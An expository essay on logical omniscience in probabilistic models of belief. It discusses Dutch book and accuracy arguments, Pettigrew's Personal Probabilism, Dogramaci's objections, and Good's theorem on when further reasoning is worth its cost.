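# Logical omniscience and idealisation in probabilistic models of belief

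## Probabilities as degrees of belief, and what the standard model assumes

A probabilistic model of belief represents a person's opinions as numbers. It gives each claim the person has a view about a credence, or degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who leans slightly towards rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use such models to describe what people think and to state what a rational person ought to think. Some of the core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes. People who hold that rational credences obey the laws of probability usually call themselves Bayesians.

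Nearly all of this work assumes that the agent is certain of every logical truth, however long or obscure, and has a complete list of the ways things might be. Both are idealisations, assumptions that the modeller makes for simplicity or to state a standard, knowing that no real person satisfies them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three uses of the word "probability": an agent's degree of confidence, the support that evidence lends to a claim (as seismological data might support a prediction of an earthquake in California), and physical probability, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying within 10,000 years. Credences are degrees of confidence, though a sensible person's credences will take account of both evidence and physical chances.

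### The axioms and conditionalization

The usual way to set up such a model starts from possible worlds. A possible world is a way that everything might be, or at least everything that bears on the questions at hand. Write Ω for the set of all the worlds under consideration. A claim then corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true: for one throw of a die there are six worlds, and "the number is even" corresponds to the set {2, 4, 6}. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. In their elementary form, with P(A) for the credence in A, they are:

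1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every claim A.
2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no world in common.

Credences that satisfy these axioms are called coherent. The axioms assign 1 to the whole set and 0 to the empty set, and otherwise only constrain how credences relate to one another, so two people can both be coherent and disagree about almost everything.

The conditional probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), if P(B) is above zero. The rule of conditionalization is that an agent who learns E, and nothing more, should replace each old credence P(A) with P(A | E).

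Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of fair coins and bent coins, and a bent coin lands heads three times in four. Someone takes out a coin at random and tosses it once. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of coin type and result.

| World | Credence before the toss | Credence after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, heads | 0.250 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin, tails | 0.250 | 0 |
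| Bent coin, heads | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Bent coin, tails | 0.125 | 0 |

The credence in heads before the toss is 0.250 + 0.375 = 0.625. Conditionalization only rules out worlds and rescales the credences in those that remain. When the coin lands heads, the credences in the two tails worlds drop to zero, and dividing the other two by 0.625 makes them add up to 1 again. The credence that the coin is bent rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the credence in heads on a second toss is now 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65.

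### Three demands on the agent's logic

The model's demand for superhuman reasoning is easier to see than in the coin example if credences attach to sentences of a formal language instead of sets of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both versions. In the sentence version, the second axiom requires P(T) = 1 for every logical truth T, and the third requires P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are logically incompatible.

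The first demand, credence 1 in every logical truth, is the second axiom. To derive the demand about consequences, suppose that A entails B. Then A is incompatible with not-B, so by the third axiom P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B). Since "B or not-B" is a logical truth, P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). No credence can exceed 1, so P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, which rearranges to P(A) ≤ P(B). An agent must therefore never have more credence in a claim than in anything that follows from it. Equivalent claims must get equal credence, because each entails the other.

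A person is logically omniscient if they are certain of every logical truth and their credences respect every logical consequence. The version with sets of worlds has the same requirements, but they are easier to overlook. If all the worlds are logically possible, a logical truth holds in every world and so corresponds to Ω, and two logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same set. The model therefore cannot represent a person who is confident of one sentence and doubtful of the other, because that set can have only one credence.

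An example from Pettigrew's (2020) *Logical ignorance and logical learning* shows how demanding the probability axioms are. A first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables meets Peirce's law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The arrow is the "if … then" of elementary logic, which is false only when the left side is true and the right side false. The formula can therefore be false only if p is false while (p → q) → p is true. But when p is false, p → q is true, which makes (p → q) → p false. So the formula is always true. This argument is short, but nobody grasps it instantly, and a student who uses a truth table instead has four rows to fill in. Pettigrew judges, persuasively, that the student is not irrational to be less than certain at the start and to grow more confident with each row. Yet the axioms require credence 1 in the formula before the student has begun. They also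 leave the student nothing to learn, because conditionalizing on a claim that already has credence 1 changes no credences.

The other standard example is older and concerns consequences more than logical truths. Leonard Savage, a statistician and one of the founders of the modern theory, published *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), "personal probability" being his term for credence. Hacking (1988), *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 reply, opens with Savage's problem, in which a person must risk money on a remote digit of pi. The person would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize was worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox.

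Most people who had to bet on the billionth digit of pi would give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1, and would pay up to about ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 7. These credences add up to 1, but the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic determine the digit. Anyone who is certain of those must, by the demand about consequences, also be certain of the right digit, so the ticket is worth either a dollar or nothing to them. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts is called logical uncertainty.

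Hacking pointed out that the difficulty is general and that pi is a rather mild instance of it, since anyone willing to do the computation can find the digit by a known procedure. In other cases, there may be no known procedure for finding out whether a hypothesis follows from the evidence, or someone may know one that is unavailable to the person making the decision. He proposed letting a person's model include logically impossible worlds until the person has ruled them out.

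An agent also needs logical knowledge every time it learns from evidence. To update on the coin toss, it needs P(heads | bent), which the description of the bent coin supplies directly. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on a website for AI alignment research, makes the general point that nobody can work out how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence without knowing what the hypothesis implies. Working out what a theory of the climate implies may take weeks of computation, and a scientist who has not yet done it cannot update as the rule prescribes.

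### The same problem for knowledge

Philosophers first met this difficulty in non-numerical models of knowledge. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded the branch of logic that analyses knowledge using possible worlds. On this analysis, a person knows a claim if it is true in every world compatible with the person's information. Whatever follows logically from the claim is also true in all of those worlds, so the person automatically knows it. Jago's *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006) lists seven conditions of this kind, including knowledge of every valid sentence and closure under logical equivalence, which match two of the demands on credences. The strongest is closure under entailment, under which anyone who knows a claim knows everything it entails.

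Hintikka saw the problem himself, though not under its present name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), he conceded early in the book that we cannot infer that someone knows q merely because q follows from something he knows, since he may not see that it follows. Hintikka kept his rules but reinterpreted them. On the new reading, if an argument that the person would accept leads from what he knows to q, it is "indefensible" for him to keep saying that he does not know whether q. Jago argues that this fails, and I think he is right on the evidence he gives. Some sentences are too long for any physical person to parse, so no argument containing them could persuade anyone. Once we repair the definition to allow for this, it means only that q is provable from what the person knows, which was never in dispute.

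In Hintikka's logic, someone who knows two premises must also know whatever follows from them jointly. Probability theory requires less when the premises are uncertain, because the small doubts about each premise can add up. Someone with credence 0.9 in each of two premises must have credence of at least 0.8 in the joint conclusion, and with ten such premises the minimum falls to zero. If the premises are certain, as they are for the digits of pi, the conclusion must be certain too.

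### A complete list of possibilities

The other assumption concerns Ω, the whole set of worlds. The second axiom gives Ω a credence of 1, so the agent is certain that it includes the actual world. The die has six worlds and a coin toss has two, heads and tails, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, in discussing the earliest definitions of probability, that a coin could presumably also land on its edge.

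Savage's theory of decision has the same starting point. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, set out its parts: a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and an idealized rational agent's preferences over those acts. An act is a function from states to consequences, so a full description of an act gives its consequence in every state. If a state is left out of the set, no act's description includes it, and the agent cannot prefer one act to another because of what would happen in that state.

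An omitted world has no credence at all, whereas a world with credence zero is still in the model, even though conditionalization can never raise its credence. Suppose that the coin from the drawer lands heads ten times running. The odds are now about 58 to 1 in favour of the bent coin over the fair one, which gives the bent coin a credence of about 0.98. A coin with two heads would have made the run certain, but the table has no row for it, and conditionalizing on more heads cannot add one.

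### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

We can extend an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to distinguish several kinds of ignorance. Zoe wants to feed the hens, but only if there is no dog in the yard. She can hear a hen clucking but cannot see the yard, and the dog never barks, so she cannot tell whether it is there. The two basic claims, that a hen is in the yard and that a dog is in the yard, give four possible worlds. The clucking rules out the two without a hen, leaving two.

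Zoe is uncertain about the dog because she doesn't know a fact, which she could learn by looking over the fence. The standard model represents this easily by treating both worlds as possible and assigning each a credence.

Now suppose Zoe knows that the gate is always shut when the dog is in the yard, and also knows that the gate is open, but has not put the two together. She could work out that the dog is not in the yard without any further observation, and under the model she is incoherent as long as her credence that it is there stays above zero. Failing to see a consequence may feel the same as lacking evidence. A person betting on a digit of pi feels much like a person betting on a die under a cup, although the theory allows only the second to be uncertain.

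If a fox is in the yard but Zoe has never conceived of that possibility, she has no credence in it, high or low. This is called unawareness. More careful logic would not help her, because nothing she believes implies that a fox is there. Standard epistemic logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, assumes from the start that the chosen basic claims exhaust the possibilities, so it has no place for a new one that turns up later.

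Finally, Zoe may think of an escaped leopard, judge it too unlikely to bother with, and leave it out. Her list of worlds is then the same as if leopards had never occurred to her. But because she did consider one, she can say what she left out, estimate at least roughly how probable it is, and put it back if she hears growling.

### Why coin tossing conceals the difficulty

Pettigrew observes that requiring omniscience seems natural in the problems to which Bayesians first applied their methods. A typical problem is to compare two hypotheses about a coin using a record of twenty tosses. The tosses can come out in 1,048,576 different orders, but if they are independent, only the number of heads matters for the comparison, which leaves 21 cases. The model also requires certainty that a coin which did not land heads landed tails, and at least as much confidence in heads on the first toss as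 in heads on the first two. Anyone who understands the set-up sees these things immediately, and so already meets the requirements. The list of possibilities is complete because the person who poses the problem stipulates it, excluding landings on the edge.

According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, which argues for looking beyond Bayesian decision theory, Savage firmly held that the theory was valid only in a "small world", where people can always think a decision through before making it. He recognised that some decisions are made in a large world, where people cannot work out every choice before it arises.

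Bayesians cannot easily treat logical omniscience as a convenient assumption for small problems and drop it elsewhere. As Pettigrew explains, the best-known arguments for having coherent credences at all seem to require it.

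## Why the standard arguments demand logical omniscience, and a weaker rule

The two main arguments for coherent credences are the Dutch book argument, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and the accuracy-dominance argument, which James Joyce published in 1998. The first concerns bets, and the second concerns the distance between credences and the truth. Each is meant to show that a person with incoherent credences has an alternative that is better in every world. Whether the person must also be logically omniscient depends on which worlds we include.

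### The Dutch book argument

The argument needs a premise that links credences to bets. In Pettigrew's version, someone with credence p in a claim must be willing to pay any amount less than p × S for a bet that pays S if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A person who is 70% confident of rain must therefore accept any price below $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains. If S is negative, the person is selling the bet, so they must also be willing to sell that $10 bet for any price above $7.

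Suppose someone's credences require them to accept each of several bets that together lose money in every world. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The person would have been better off in every world if they had refused all the bets. The argument assumes that it is irrational to choose an option when an available alternative is better in every world, and that credences are irrational if they require irrational choices.

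Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. They must pay $5.90 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains, and another $5.90 for a bet that returns $10 if it does not. They spend $11.80 and get back $10 whatever the weather, so they lose $1.80. De Finetti proved that, if the worlds are the logically possible ones, a bookie can make a Dutch book against exactly those people who violate the probability axioms.

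The student who met Peirce's law in the last section has the same problem. If her credence in the formula is 0.7 when she starts her truth table, she must sell a $10 bet on it for $7.10. The formula is true in every logically possible world, so she always pays out $10 and loses $2.90.

A person with credence 0.1 in each candidate for the billionth digit of pi is open to a Dutch book. A bookie who has looked up the digit can sell them nine-cent tickets on the nine wrong digits, each paying a dollar if its digit is correct, and they lose 81 cents. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematics, credits Eells with the general point that the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the other person does not. A bookie who had peeked under the cup could take money just as reliably from someone betting on a die. The only difference is that the theory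 includes worlds in which the die shows another number but none in which pi has another digit, so only the bets on pi count as a Dutch book.

Pettigrew does not endorse Dutch book arguments, to which philosophers have raised many objections. He sets the argument out because it is one of the main reasons people feel pressure to accept logical omniscience. Anyone who thinks that losing bets is a failure of prudence rather than of belief will want an argument that does not involve money.

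### The accuracy-dominance argument

A scoring rule gives each credence a penalty for its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A common penalty is the square of that distance. A credence of 0.7 in rain gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The penalty for a set of credences is the sum of their individual penalties.

The argument also allows other scoring rules, provided they are continuous and strictly proper. A rule is strictly proper if a person with credence p expects a lower penalty from p than from any other number. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain expects a squared penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from holding 0.7. They would expect 0.25 from 0.9 and 0.30 from certainty, so they have no reason to change their credence. If the penalty were the unsquared distance, they would expect 0.42 from 0.7 and only 0.30 from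 certainty. The argument excludes that rule because it would reward people for exaggerating their confidence.

The argument then assumes that credences are irrational if some other credences in the same claims have a lower penalty in every world. The person with 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With 0.5 in each, the penalty would be 0.50 either way. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that a set of credences violates the axioms if and only if some other set has a lower penalty in every logically possible world.

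For the student with credence 0.7 in Peirce's law, the two arguments look like this.

| | If the formula is true | If the formula is false |
|---|---|---|
| Result of selling a $10 bet on it for $7.10 | −$2.90 | +$7.10 |
| Penalty for credence 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Penalty for credence 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both arguments count against her only if we delete the last column. If we keep it, the bet might win, and a credence of 0.7 might turn out more accurate than certainty.

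### Which worlds should count

Hacking noticed in 1967 that the Dutch book argument must count only logically possible worlds to derive the axioms, and must count all of them to show that nobody can make a Dutch book against a coherent person. People who want both results therefore count exactly the logically possible worlds. If we instead keep logically impossible worlds until the person has ruled them out, as Hacking proposed, the argument no longer yields the full axioms.

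Pettigrew defends this choice by first asking what is wrong with a very small set, one that contains only the actual world. Using that set confuses the rational choice with the best one, because it makes a person irrational whenever they choose something that turns out worse than an alternative, as when they turn down a lottery ticket that goes on to win.

Suppose we count every metaphysically possible world, meaning every world that could really have been actual. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no metaphysically possible world in which Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and Ture was not. But someone who does not know about the name change cannot rule this out, and is not irrational for that. Pettigrew thinks we should treat logic the same way. A person who has never worked through a proof that there are infinitely many primes may not have ruled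 out a world where there are finitely many.

All three verdicts rest on a rough account of rationality, on which being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources, as judged from one's own limited perspective. On this account, the worlds that count are the personally possible ones, which the person has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other kind of thinking. Hacking came to identify these with the worlds compatible with what the person knows. Pettigrew avoids defining them by knowledge or belief, because some philosophers doubt that people have such all-or-nothing attitudes in addition to their credences.

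This is a good account of why dominance is persuasive. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can see, without knowing the weather, that 0.5 in each would be more accurate. The student halfway through her truth table would also be more accurate if she were certain, but she has not yet done the work that would show her this.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, rejects the accuracy argument more bluntly, because an accurate attitude need not be rational. If you know of no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a belief in it is accurate but not rational. He is right about Fermat, but his point alone doesn't explain why the argument seems so convincing when the subject is the weather. Hacking's choice of worlds explains both cases.

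### Personal Probabilism

Pettigrew calls the resulting rule Personal Probabilism. Each world is represented by a list with one number for each claim in which the person has a credence: 1 if the claim is true in that world and 0 if it is false. For "it will rain" and "it will not rain", a world where it rains gives (1, 0) and a world where it does not gives (0, 1). The person's credences must be a weighted average of the lists for their personally possible worlds, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Any weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) adds up to 1, so the rule allows credences of 0.5 and 0.5 but not 0.6 and 0.6.

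Such an average protects a person from Dutch books. If we average a bet's payout over the worlds, using the same weights, we get exactly p × S, which is more than the person paid. Every bet they accept therefore makes a profit on average, so the bets together cannot lose in every world. The accuracy argument can be shown on a graph, where the weighted averages of (1, 0) and (0, 1) form the straight line between those two points and (0.6, 0.6) lies off it. Moving to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the credences closer to both ends.

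Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is equivalent to "A or B". For instance, A could be "Ann has a key", B could be "Ben has a key", and C could be "It is not the case that neither Ann nor Ben has a key". Someone who has read the three sentences but has not yet worked out this equivalence has eight personally possible worlds.

| World | A | B | C | After untangling C | After learning that A and B exclude each other |
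|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | possible | ruled out |
| 2 | true | true | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| 3 | true | false | true | possible | possible |
| 4 | true | false | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| 5 | false | true | true | possible | possible |
| 6 | false | true | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| 7 | false | false | true | ruled out | ruled out |
| 8 | false | false | false | possible | possible |

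Let c(A) be the person's credence in A. With all eight worlds open, the rule permits any credences. Suppose c(A) = 0.4, c(B) = 0.3 and c(C) = 0.2, so that the disjunction C is less credible than either A or B. We can weight each world as if the three sentences were independent, so that world 1 gets 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024, world 2 gets 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096, and so on. The weighted average then equals these credences, and the same method works for any three numbers from 0 to 1.

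Then the person works out what C means, and only worlds 1, 3, 5 and 8 remain. Now c(C) is the combined weight of worlds 1, 3 and 5. The weights of worlds 1 and 3 make up c(A), and those of worlds 1 and 5 make up c(B). So c(C) is at least as large as either of the other two. It also cannot exceed their sum, since the sum counts the weight of world 1 twice. The credences satisfy the rule exactly when

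c(A), c(B) ≤ c(C) ≤ c(A) + c(B).

With 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B, the person's credence in C must lie between 0.4 and 0.7. If their credence in C stays at 0.2, a bookie can sell them a $10 bet on A for $3.90 and buy a $10 bet on C from them for $2.10. The person then loses $1.80 in worlds 1, 3 and 8 and $11.80 in world 5. Before they untangled C, the same bets were not a Dutch book, because the person would have gained $8.20 in worlds 2 and 4.

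Finally, the person learns that there is only one key, so A and B cannot both be true. This removes World 1, so adding c(A) and c(B) no longer counts any world twice, and c(C) must equal their sum, 0.7, as the ordinary additivity axiom requires. The person worked out C by reasoning and may have heard about the key from a locksmith, but in the model both discoveries remove worlds. As Hacking observed, the other standard requirements return in the same way. For instance, once a person has learned that a sentence is a logical truth, their credence in it must be 1.

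None of the three sentences states that C means "A or B", so the person never had a credence in what they learned. The next section discusses how credences should change in such a case.

### Can anyone break the rule?

Dogramaci argues that a rule like this one is empty. His target was a close relative, Williams's "doxastic probabilism" in *Rational Illogicality*. Williams was concerned with people who are unsure about logic itself. Sentences such as "this sentence is not true" have led some philosophers to deny that every claim of the form "P or not-P" is a logical truth, and Williams thinks a reasonable person could be undecided about this. He therefore replaced the logically possible worlds with those that might be actual as far as the person is concerned. He left this notion undefined, except to say that a claim must be true for a person if and only if it holds in all of those worlds.

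Dogramaci worries that whenever someone seems to break the rule, we can say that they treat more things as possible than we thought. Suppose a student follows Descartes's argument and is certain that he is thinking, but remains unsure that he exists. On Williams's view, he has done nothing wrong as long as, for him, it might be that he does not exist. Or suppose someone gives rain a credence of 0.5 and snow 0.5, but "rain or snow" only 0.75. They would be breaking the rule if they thought it could not both rain and snow, but we can always suppose that they think it could. Dogramaci holds that it is never correct to call a person irrational when we could avoid doing so merely by crediting them with another possibility. He finds this claim highly plausible but says he has no argument for it.

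Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has confused the claim that there is no sentence everyone must be certain of with the claim that nobody is ever required to be certain of anything. The first claim is true, but it does not imply the second, and the rule would be empty only if the second were true. Pettigrew has often proved the formula (p → q) → (not-q → not-p) and checked its truth table, so he has ruled out every world in which it is false, and the rule requires him to be certain of it. He could still break the rule, because ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes. If the connection between them failed one day, he might have a credence of 0.5 in the formula.

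The charge of confusion is logically correct, but it does not answer Dogramaci's argument, which was about how we decide which worlds are possible for a given person. Pettigrew's example answers it better. If a world stays possible as long as a person sincerely thinks it might be actual, then Dogramaci is right and nobody can break the rule. On Pettigrew's account, a person rules out worlds by observing and reasoning. If a student follows a proof and then insists that the conclusion might be false, her insistence does not make the worlds where it is false possible again.

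This also lets Pettigrew avoid a dilemma that Dogramaci raised for Williams. Williams had suggested, in comments on a draft, that a person who accepts classical logic has only the possibilities that classical logic allows. Then nobody who accepts classical logic could reasonably doubt a remote theorem while being confident of the axioms, and the demand for logical omniscience would return. Pettigrew can avoid this because he limits a person's possibilities by the reasoning they have done rather than by the logic they accept.

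Personal Probabilism needs an account of when reasoning rules out a world, and he offers only a sketch. On one version, a person has ruled out a world if a reliable process leads them to a set of worlds that does not include it. But reliable processes sometimes fail. Andrew Wiles's first public proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error. A mathematician who had checked it by a generally reliable method and missed the error would count as having ruled out every world in which the theorem is false, and would be required to be certain of the theorem because of a flawed proof. If we demand an infallible process instead, human reasoning rules out almost nothing, and the rule becomes nearly as empty as Dogramaci feared. So Personal Probabilism has content, but how much depends on a standard for ruling out worlds that nobody has yet supplied.

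### Dogramaci's alternative

Dogramaci's own solution also starts from Hacking, but it relies on knowledge instead of possible worlds. If you have considered a claim and can know it, your credence in it should be 1. If you have considered two claims and can know that they are not both true, your credence in "one or the other" should be the sum of your credences in each. He writes "can know" rather than "know" because otherwise people could escape the requirement by refusing to believe what is evident to them.

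The condition that you have considered the claim, or ought to have, comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who pointed out in 1986 that good thinkers avoid cluttering their minds. Someone who believes that birds fly doesn't need to infer that either birds fly or the moon is made of cheese. Harman added that if you have an interest in a claim, or ought to, and you recognise that it follows from what you believe, you must believe it.

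These norms concern a person's credences at a single time. Dogramaci thinks the fundamental norms are dynamic, meaning that they govern how a person revises credences by reasoning. Suppose you are considering P and Q, you can know that P is true only if Q is, and you have less credence in Q than in P. You are then required to raise your credence in Q or lower your credence in P, and to do so because of what you know about their connection. In his example, a detective who knows that exactly one of the butler and the maid committed the murder must revise her credences in each one's guilt until they add up to 1.

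His main reason for thinking there are such norms is an analogy with ordinary belief. A person who believes P and sees that Q follows should make their beliefs fit together by inferring Q from P, or by giving up P because Q is false. A norm that applies only to the final beliefs would also be satisfied if the person reached them in some bizarre way. The analogy is convincing up to a point, and it identifies something that Personal Probabilism leaves out, since a person whose credences came to fit together because of a blow to the head would still satisfy Pettigrew's rule.

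The two approaches agree about the three sentences about keys. Once the reader can know that A is never true without C, it is a mistake to have credence 0.4 in A and 0.2 in C. They also share a weakness. Dogramaci accepts that he should have credence 1 that he has hands, since he is in a position to know it, and Pettigrew allows that seeing a goat rules out every world in which there is no goat there. By the premise about bets, someone with credence 1 that there is a goat there should risk a million dollars on it to win a cent. Most people who can see a goat would refuse that bet, and it is hard to believe that they are irrational.

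"In a position to know" also needs explaining, and Dogramaci says he has no analysis of it. He assumes that we can know what follows by a simple step, and that we cannot know a remote theorem without a proof. But he points out that any consequence in elementary logic can be reached by enough simple steps. A person doesn't have to take all of them because they have no interest in most of the intermediate results. This works for consequences the person doesn't care about, but it is less clear that it works for someone who badly wants to know whether a theorem is true, and who therefore has a reason to be interested in the next step of its proof.

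### Does omniscience return?

Another objection to Personal Probabilism is that it has the same problem as the old rule. The old rule was too demanding because it required certainty in any claim that is true in every logically possible world, even if no one realises that it is. Perhaps a claim can also be true in all of a person's personally possible worlds without the person realising, in which case requiring certainty is just as unreasonable.

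Pettigrew answers that the cases are not parallel. A claim holds in all of a person's remaining worlds only if the person's own thinking has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and he says that this cannot happen without the person realising it. This seems right when a single piece of reasoning rules out all of those worlds, as when someone has just completed the truth table for Peirce's law and knows the result.

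The rule is much less convincing when a person rules out worlds a few at a time. Consider a sudoku with a single solution. A solver who understands the rules of the puzzle has ruled out every grid with a repeated digit in a row, column or box, and reading the printed digits rules out every grid that disagrees with them. Only one grid is left, so the rule seems to require certainty about every square before the solver has filled any in. Pettigrew's own example suggests this reading. He says that learning that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup rules out every world in which England won it, provided that one has already learned that only one team can win and that the two teams are different. In this example, the three pieces of knowledge rule out worlds together without a separate step of reasoning to combine them. Anyone can combine three pieces, but a sudoku has dozens.

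Pettigrew could reply that the solver has not ruled out a grid until they notice that it breaks a rule. His answer to the objection would then be correct, but understanding a rule would not be enough to remove all the worlds that violate it. The model would also need a theory of which consequences a person has noticed, and Pettigrew explicitly leaves open how to model the reasoning.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, thinks that impossible worlds are the wrong tool for such cases. He describes making a chess move that let his opponent checkmate him in two, although he already knew every fact that someone might have used to explain the danger to him. In his view, he failed to put those facts together. He asks what impossible situation he is supposed to have believed in, perhaps one in which the bishop could not move, and finds no plausible answer. The criticism is fair as an account of how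 a chess player thinks. It weakens Hacking's point about the Dutch book and accuracy arguments less, because that point requires only that the player had not ruled out that the move was safe. Other models of missed consequences, some of which do without impossible worlds, come later.

The reply to the objection therefore succeeds only if "ruled out" means that the person has worked out the combined effect of what they know. On that reading, Personal Probabilism requires no more logical reasoning than a person has already done. It also allows a student who never starts the truth table to keep her credence of 0.7 in Peirce's law indefinitely, because she has ruled nothing out. If she is making a mistake, it must be that she didn't do reasoning that was worth the effort.

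## When reasoning is worth its cost, and how credences should change after it

A student who leaves her credence in Peirce's law at 0.7 and never starts the truth table does not break Personal Probabilism. Most teachers would still criticise her if she had a pencil and five free minutes, and her exam mark depended on the answer. As Pettigrew notes, Hacking saw in 1967 how to justify this criticism. The justification rests on a theorem about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good published the same year.

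### Good's theorem and the price of a digit

The theorem answers an old puzzle about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct relative to its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces an early version of the answer to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. In her example, someone has drawn a card from a full pack and laid it face down, so the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. A closer look reveals a mark on the back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a court card, so the probability is now 1/5. Hosiasson answered that people who bet on the fuller evidence can expect to gain at least as much. Frank Ramsey reached a similar result in a note he never published, and Savage proved one in 1954.

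Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks the real advance was defining the practical value of a set of credences. In a given world, that value is the utility of the option those credences lead the person to choose. Suppose there is a $10 prize for naming the billionth digit of pi, and someone with a credence of 0.1 in each digit chooses 7. Their credences are worth $10 in the world where the digit is 7 and nothing in the other nine.

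Good's theorem concerns a person who maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalization. They can choose an act now, or make an observation first and then choose. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from worlds where the observation has result k. To calculate it, multiply the utility of act j in each of those worlds by the current credence in that world, and add up the products. Then

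value of choosing now = maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

value of observing first = Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k)

A person who observes a result before choosing can pick a different act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. Observing first is never worth less than choosing now, because the person could ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. It is worth more unless a single act is best whatever the result.

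In the pi bet, j is the digit the person names and k is the digit a computation would show. If they match, f(j, k) is 0.1 × $10 = $1, and otherwise it is zero. Naming any digit now is therefore worth $1. Computing first is worth $10, because the person can then name the matching digit for each of the ten possible results, and each contributes $1.

Good assumed that the observation costs next to nothing. Reasoning takes time and effort, so on Pettigrew's account a person ought to reason further if the cost is less than the expected gain in the later decision. If we measure utility in dollars, a person should compute the digit if doing so costs less than $9. If the program shows the wrong digit one time in ten, naming the digit it shows has an expected value of $9, and the limit on the cost of running it falls to $8.

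The credences of 0.1 need not come from a proof. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) also gives a credence of about 1/10 to each possible value of pi's digit in position 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody has proved that pi is normal, which would imply that each digit turns up a tenth of the time in the long run. A $10 prize for naming the digit in that position is also worth $1 to a guesser and $10 to someone who knows the answer. But every known method of computing it would need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, so guessing is the rational choice.

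The result depends on the decision theory used. Pettigrew notes that it differs for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, as in Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, and for people whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers.

### Does tolerating ignorance excuse laziness?

If rationality demands omniscience, every theorem a person learns brings them closer to the ideal. Personal Probabilism removes that incentive, but Good's theorem still gives a ground for criticising someone who never reasons. Suppose the student will win $10 for saying correctly whether Peirce's law is a logical truth. If she answers now, she will say yes and expect $7. If she completes a truth table first, she can expect $10, so skipping it is a mistake unless she would give up more than $3 to avoid working out its four rows.

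This standard depends on both the claim and the person. Pettigrew has taught de Morgan's laws, the rules for moving "not" across "and" and "or", and has worked through the proof many times. He would be irrational to doubt them, but a beginner might not be, because the proof would take the beginner far more effort. We also don't have to decide in general which contradictions are obvious and which are subtle, because the standard already depends on how much effort it takes to find them.

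The theorem also has a version without prizes. The student expects her credences to become more accurate if she finishes the table. With the squared penalty, her expected penalty falls from 0.21 to zero. Pettigrew leaves her to decide how much effort that improvement is worth. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy, and has no decision that depends on Peirce's law, can leave the table blank, which seems right for a formula nobody will ever use.

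The theorem's implications for overconfidence are harder to accept. The expected gain is calculated from credences that the person has not yet checked. If the student's credence in the law were 0.99, the truth table would be worth only ten cents to her, even if her confidence came from a hunch. A person who is certain, for no reason, that the billionth digit of pi is 7 also satisfies Personal Probabilism, since it allows all the weight to lie on one world. They expect to win $10 without computing anything and see no gain in checking. The theorem therefore gives grounds for criticising people who don't check when they know they are unsure, but not people who don't check because they are dogmatic.

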